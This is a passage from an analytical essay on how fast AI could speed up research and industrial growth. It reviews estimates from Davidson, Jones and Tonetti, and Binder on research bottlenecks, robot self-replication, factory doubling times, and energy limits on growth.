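| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.3 | no limit | none | – |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 410-fold | 1.5-fold | 18 years |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 100-fold | 6-fold | 4 years |
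| −0.5 | 0.3 | 11-fold | 54-fold | 21 months |
| −1 | 0.3 | 3.3-fold | 180-fold | 16 months |

The values −0.5 and 0.3 may not belong together. Davidson did not choose −0.5 with medicine or materials science in mind. His simulations assume a preset rate of improvement for general technology outside AI, so they do not predict how fast it would advance with AI's help. He also guessed that research on computer chips could go about 100 times as fast without more capital, which fits a physical weight of 0.1 better than 0.3. And he would dispute treating physical inputs as fixed. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he calls the slow growth of capital in his own model unrealistic, because he expects billions of AI systems to design robot factories that can copy themselves within a year.

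If he is right, a century of progress in a decade may still be possible, but for a different reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology explosion to come first and drive the industrial one. With a $\rho$ of −0.5, much of the technological progress would have to wait for industrial growth. Their conclusion therefore holds only if thinking can readily replace equipment or physical production grows very fast.

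### Evidence on tasks that resist automation

Jones reports evidence for strong bottlenecks within research. An earlier study he co-authored estimated a parameter equivalent to $\rho$ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field, and about −1 in the median field. However, the study looked at how the people on a team complement one another, so it is only indirect evidence about how thinking and equipment complement each other.

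In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money towards whatever AI can't do, which eases the bottleneck. With a parameter of −1 and 30% of spending on tasks that AI cannot improve, unlimited AI makes progress 11 times as fast, compared with 3.3 times in the table. A single laboratory can buy more microscopes this way, but the world's laboratories together can add them only as fast as factories make them.

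Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do, progress can become at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225 times. These limits assume that telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive along with AI, so the realistic figures are lower.

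Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for similar effects across the American economy. (This is Charles Jones, a different economist.) They estimate that machines' productivity on automated tasks has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than people's productivity on the tasks they still do. Yet total factor productivity in private business grew by only 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They attribute the gap to "weak links", the slowly improving human tasks that the rest of production depends on.

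Computers are their most striking example. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computing's share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became abundant.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future and find that growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. Output per person is only 4% above its old trend by 2040, and 19% above it by 2060. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so the same weak links hold it back. In a separate calculation, they find that output would rise by just 50% if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks, which they put at a third of GDP.

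Jones and Tonetti get the 4% by projecting the historical pace of automation forward, so it is not a forecast for the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, which begins after AI has caught up with human researchers. When Jones and Tonetti add a one-off 25% increase in research productivity, the gain after 20 years rises from 4% to 22%, so the result is sensitive to how much AI helps research. They also assume a typical value from earlier studies for the strength of the weak links (equivalent to a $\rho$ of −1). They relied on estimates from ChatGPT for the share of tasks already automated, and they warn that their numbers will change. Their paper is better evidence that weak links have mattered in the past than that they will limit growth to any particular rate.

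### Differences between fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Jones similarly expects that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics or software design, but that progress might speed up only modestly where experiments are a large share of the work.

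A checked proof settles a mathematical question, and neither finding the proof nor checking it requires a laboratory. But even many new theorems would add little to total factor productivity until people or machines used them.

Developing a cancer drug takes many more steps. In an example from Jones, researchers identify a mutation that causes cancer, work out the structure and function of the relevant protein, and look for a compound that disrupts its effects. They must then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI could greatly speed up the design, but the tests would still take place in laboratories and clinics.

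Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find the same unevenness within the research process. For example, AI tools help strongly with design and more subtly with choosing questions. *AI in Science* also contrasts biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where informative anomalies are rare. So a field can be quick at one stage and slow at the next, and biology may produce many more candidates long before it produces many more treatments.

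## How fast robots and factories could reproduce themselves

A shortage of equipment would hold back research less if an automated economy could make more equipment quickly. Davidson and Hadshar give two more reasons to expect physical growth to start later than AI progress and to be slower at first. AI research involves a fairly narrow range of tasks, all done on computers, while physical work is far more varied. Building a complex factory from scratch also takes longer than training an AI system.

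### Three stages

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A worker might wear a camera and microphone so that AI can follow each movement and give advice on the spot. AI could also improve the running of whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. In the forum version of their note, Davidson and Hadshar say this could take a few years. They multiply three factors:

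- Each worker produces twice as much, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over the average.
- The manual workforce doubles as people whose office jobs have gone take up physical work.

That makes 12, which they round to 10. The estimate is probably too high. The factors overlap, because top firms do better partly by employing better workers. The calculation also leaves out the extra machines and materials this work would need. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, reports that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the spread between good and bad factories to things AI could fix, such as poor management.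 His measure counts machines and materials as well as labour, so it may not be comparable with the threefold figure, but it is more relevant if machines are scarce. In countries where most people already do manual work, there also aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human physical labour, including the labour of making robots. A network of factories would reproduce as a whole by making the parts for its own machines, without any single robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment fits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other designs to prove more efficient.

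The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning atomic-scale machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things such as bacteria tend to reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and can absorb material more quickly. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call the second stage "autonomous replicators" and the third "atomically precise manufacturing".

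### Two estimates of about a year

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines. They get this figure from each of two methods.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, and its summary table has the fraction upside down, but the result is right.) If all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in

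$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

or about 17 months if the new machines immediately start making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two years. Complex factories often take over a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of labour, but automated factories could run day and night. They also guess that superhuman management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings it to a year or less. The estimate therefore leans heavily on that guess. It also leaves out wear, and the mines and power stations that manufacturing depends on.

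The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock would work three times as many hours, and with expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. Today's robot prices include only a small annual charge for a factory that lasts many years. If the robot population doubles every two years, the cost of new factories has to be recovered in two years instead of ten, which makes that part of a robot's cost five times as high. Building factories in a hurry is also expensive. These problems become less serious at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one to two years. They then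 halve it, because AI would replace the human thinking that may make up half the cost of a robot. (They say a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8 times, but factories are only part of a robot's cost, so the argument still holds.) They trust this method less than the other.

The note's main text gives around a year for the first doubling, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", even though the considerations just before that mostly point to shorter times. One is that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years.

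### Binder's calculation from industry accounts

Binder replaces these rough ratios with government data on 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Binder adds the equipment that each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. In simplified notation:

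$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here $x$ is the output of every industry, $Ax$ is the materials and services that production uses up, $Dx$ replaces worn equipment, and $gKx$ is the new equipment needed to grow at rate $g$. Binder solves for the largest possible $g$ and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Suppose an economy has one industry, in which producing a dollar of output a year requires 80 cents' worth of machines, uses up 50 cents of materials, and wears out 6 cents' worth of the machines. That leaves 44 cents a year for new machines, so the economy can grow by 0.44/0.80, or 55%, a year.

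Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds complications one at a time. The figures below are for factories that run around the clock except during maintenance.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
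| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The rates compound continuously, so at a rate of 0.79 the economy is 2.2 times as large after a year. With today's working schedules, the rate would be 0.56.

Delays slow growth because a half-finished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If buildings instead tied up capital for two years, that alone would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Poorer ores have a much smaller effect, with realistic increases in the cost of mining metals lowering the rate by only about 0.02.

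Oil is the more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, Binder's maximum would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The 0.70 in the table is supposed to allow for replacing fossil fuels, but it is well above both. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure in the same proportions as in the table, growth would be about 0.2 a year and doubling would take over three years. This estimate is a little pessimistic, because delays reduce growth by a smaller proportion when growth is slower.

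Consumption has the largest effect in the table and is the hardest to predict. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is roughly the doubling time from halving the growth rate before depletion and delays. Halving the rate after they are included, 0.59, would give 28 months. He argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest more than half.

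All these rates are far higher than today's economic growth of a few per cent a year. Growth is slow today partly because people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would also be of little use without workers to staff them, but an economy that can manufacture its workers would not be limited by a shortage of them.

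Binder also holds production methods fixed at first. In *Part 3*, he lets them change to suit cheap robot labour. Factories no longer need offices or payroll systems, and older methods that used more labour and less equipment become attractive again. So do cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because tying up resources in equipment that lasts for decades is very costly when the economy grows this fast. His central estimate with these changes is a doubling every four to eight months before consumption, assuming that AI eliminates all regulatory delay.

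Binder's analysis agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's but is not independent of it. He works for the organisation that published Davidson's 2023 report, and he thanks Davidson for comments on his own analysis. He and Constantin Arnscheidt also suggested to Davidson and Hadshar the method of comparing a factory's output with its capital. The two calculations share a basic idea, though Binder's covers the supply chain much more thoroughly. The economists Trammell and Korinek offer broader support, finding that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth.

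### Getting up to speed

Even once robots could do all the work, the American economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it produces too little machinery and construction. Machinery makes up about 1% of output today but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5% to almost 20%. Machines for making machines would be scarce at first. Power supply would grow slowly because electricity is already a large industry that needs a lot of equipment.

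In Binder's model of this transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production starts from almost nothing and reaches tens of millions of units within a few years. The number of robots would therefore double much faster than once a year at first, while the economy as a whole would take several years to double. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to speed up the early doublings by switching to making robots. That is plausible for robot production, but converting car factories would not add electricity generation.

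Current robot production is small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial arms, which are more established, was about 570,000 a year and had been doubling every eight years.

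The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would supply only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many.

Manufacturers can expand reducer production, which needs neither clean rooms nor the accuracy of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

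These figures mostly leave out robots that build robots, and they assume human managers, so they don't contradict a one-year doubling time later on. But they do show that the starting stock would be small. Five million robots would have to double almost eight times to reach a billion, and billions of people do physical work today.

### Chips, human tasks and regulation

Advanced chips could be a bottleneck that Binder's tables don't show. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, but a small industry can slow all the others if nothing can replace its product. In Davidson's 2023 model, chip production doubles only about every three years, though that figure is for growth before full automation.

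Binder's calculation suggests that growth would continue even if automation were much more expensive. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing power to replace a worker, his maximum rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. But his figure for computing power comes from an estimate of what the human brain does, and a tenfold test covers only part of the plausible range, which spans four orders of magnitude. The tables also don't show whether a single highly specialised machine for making chips would take too long to copy. Because the chip industry is small, an automated economy could devote far more of its resources to it than today's economy does, and robots might manage with less advanced chips. These are reasonable replies, but nobody has yet studied in detail how fast chip factories could multiply.

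Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can retrain and that the remaining task needs no rare skill. At one doubling a year, production would grow 20-fold in a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

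Jones and Tonetti give a reason to take the problem seriously. They calculate that if automation in American private business had stopped at its 1950 level, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even with machines improving at their historical pace. An economy that had automated 95% of its tasks would have more room to grow, but it would still have to automate the rest eventually. Only the tasks needed to make machines matter here, so Binder's economy can expand even if people insist on human babysitters and singers.

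Governments could also forbid or restrict the robots. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent one, because countries that allowed it would soon outproduce those that didn't. With a one-year doubling time, a two-year lead means four times the output. This argument is about politics, so the input-output tables can't support it. In his repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo argues that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, also warns against high confidence, because such forecasts apply economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been seen to work.

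### How growth would accelerate

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as manufacturers gain experience. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as production grows. If robots take half as much effort to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast, and the doubling time halves.

"The Industrial Explosion" draws on other industries because there is no reliable estimate of how quickly robot costs fall as production grows. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware and after 2 to 10 in energy. The figure for the whole economy is about 3. For robots, the paper settles on a range of 1 to 5 doublings.

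Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots \approx 6 \text{ years for 30 doublings}$$

Thirty doublings are a billion-fold increase. They take about two years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and about ten if it halves after every five. Growth is much slower at the start. In the middle case, there are only eight times as many robots after three years.

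Past experience curves may be a poor guide to this kind of acceleration. They track a product's total cost, and much of the fall in cost came from saving labour. When labour is free, the growth rate depends on how much equipment it takes to produce a given output, and that amount has risen. Binder calculates in *Part 3* that the American economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, despite seven decades of technological progress. But engineers were trying to save expensive labour, and AI could aim to save equipment instead. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that robots may get cheaper faster than factories or infrastructure do, and whichever improves slowest would then hold back the rest.

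### Limits from biology and energy

The doubling times in the series above add up to no more than six years, however many doublings it contains, so at some point they have to stop shrinking. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, based on how fast organisms reproduce, that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can multiply quickly, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an automated economy has to mine its own metals and generate its own power.

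Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth would fill up with robots before growth became that fast. About $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight reach the planet. If robots used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, the energy would support $10^{14}$ robots. People have built fewer than $10^5$ humanoids, which leaves room for nine orders of magnitude of growth, or 30 doublings.

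Binder's number of robots may be too high. He assumes that each robot uses a kilowatt and that together they use 5% of sunlight, which is more power than his advanced solar panels would deliver if they covered all the land on Earth. Correcting both assumptions leaves about $6 \times 10^{12}$ robots, but in the middle case the doubling time would still fall below a day.

The experience curves are a much bigger problem. With Davidson and Hadshar's own number of robots, the doubling time falls to about six days in the cautious case, nine hours in the middle case and 0.03 seconds in the aggressive case. Light could not cross the Earth in 0.03 seconds, so the curve must fail long before the doubling time gets that short. Nine hours is also hard to believe, because refining copper with electricity takes about a week.

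In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (2026), Binder tries to find a physical limit on how fast an economy can grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% per day. With current technology, an all-electric economy running on solar power would need about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as went into building it.

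Binder then designs a solar power system for rapid growth, assuming decades of engineering progress. The panels are thin plastic films that last one year, and batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. A version that sends electricity 1,000 kilometres takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Once he includes the factories that make it and the time they take to build, the power supply could double every 16 days at best. Across his designs, and allowing for transport, the minimum doubling time is between ten days and a month.

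This supports doubling times of weeks as a distant possibility, but not the hours that the middle experience curve implies. Binder cannot rule out several days for nanotechnology that does everything locally and so avoids long power lines. His limit applies only to energy, and he concedes that vehicles, robots and chips might be slower to reproduce because they have longer supply chains. Their minimum production times are also much harder to work out from basic physics.
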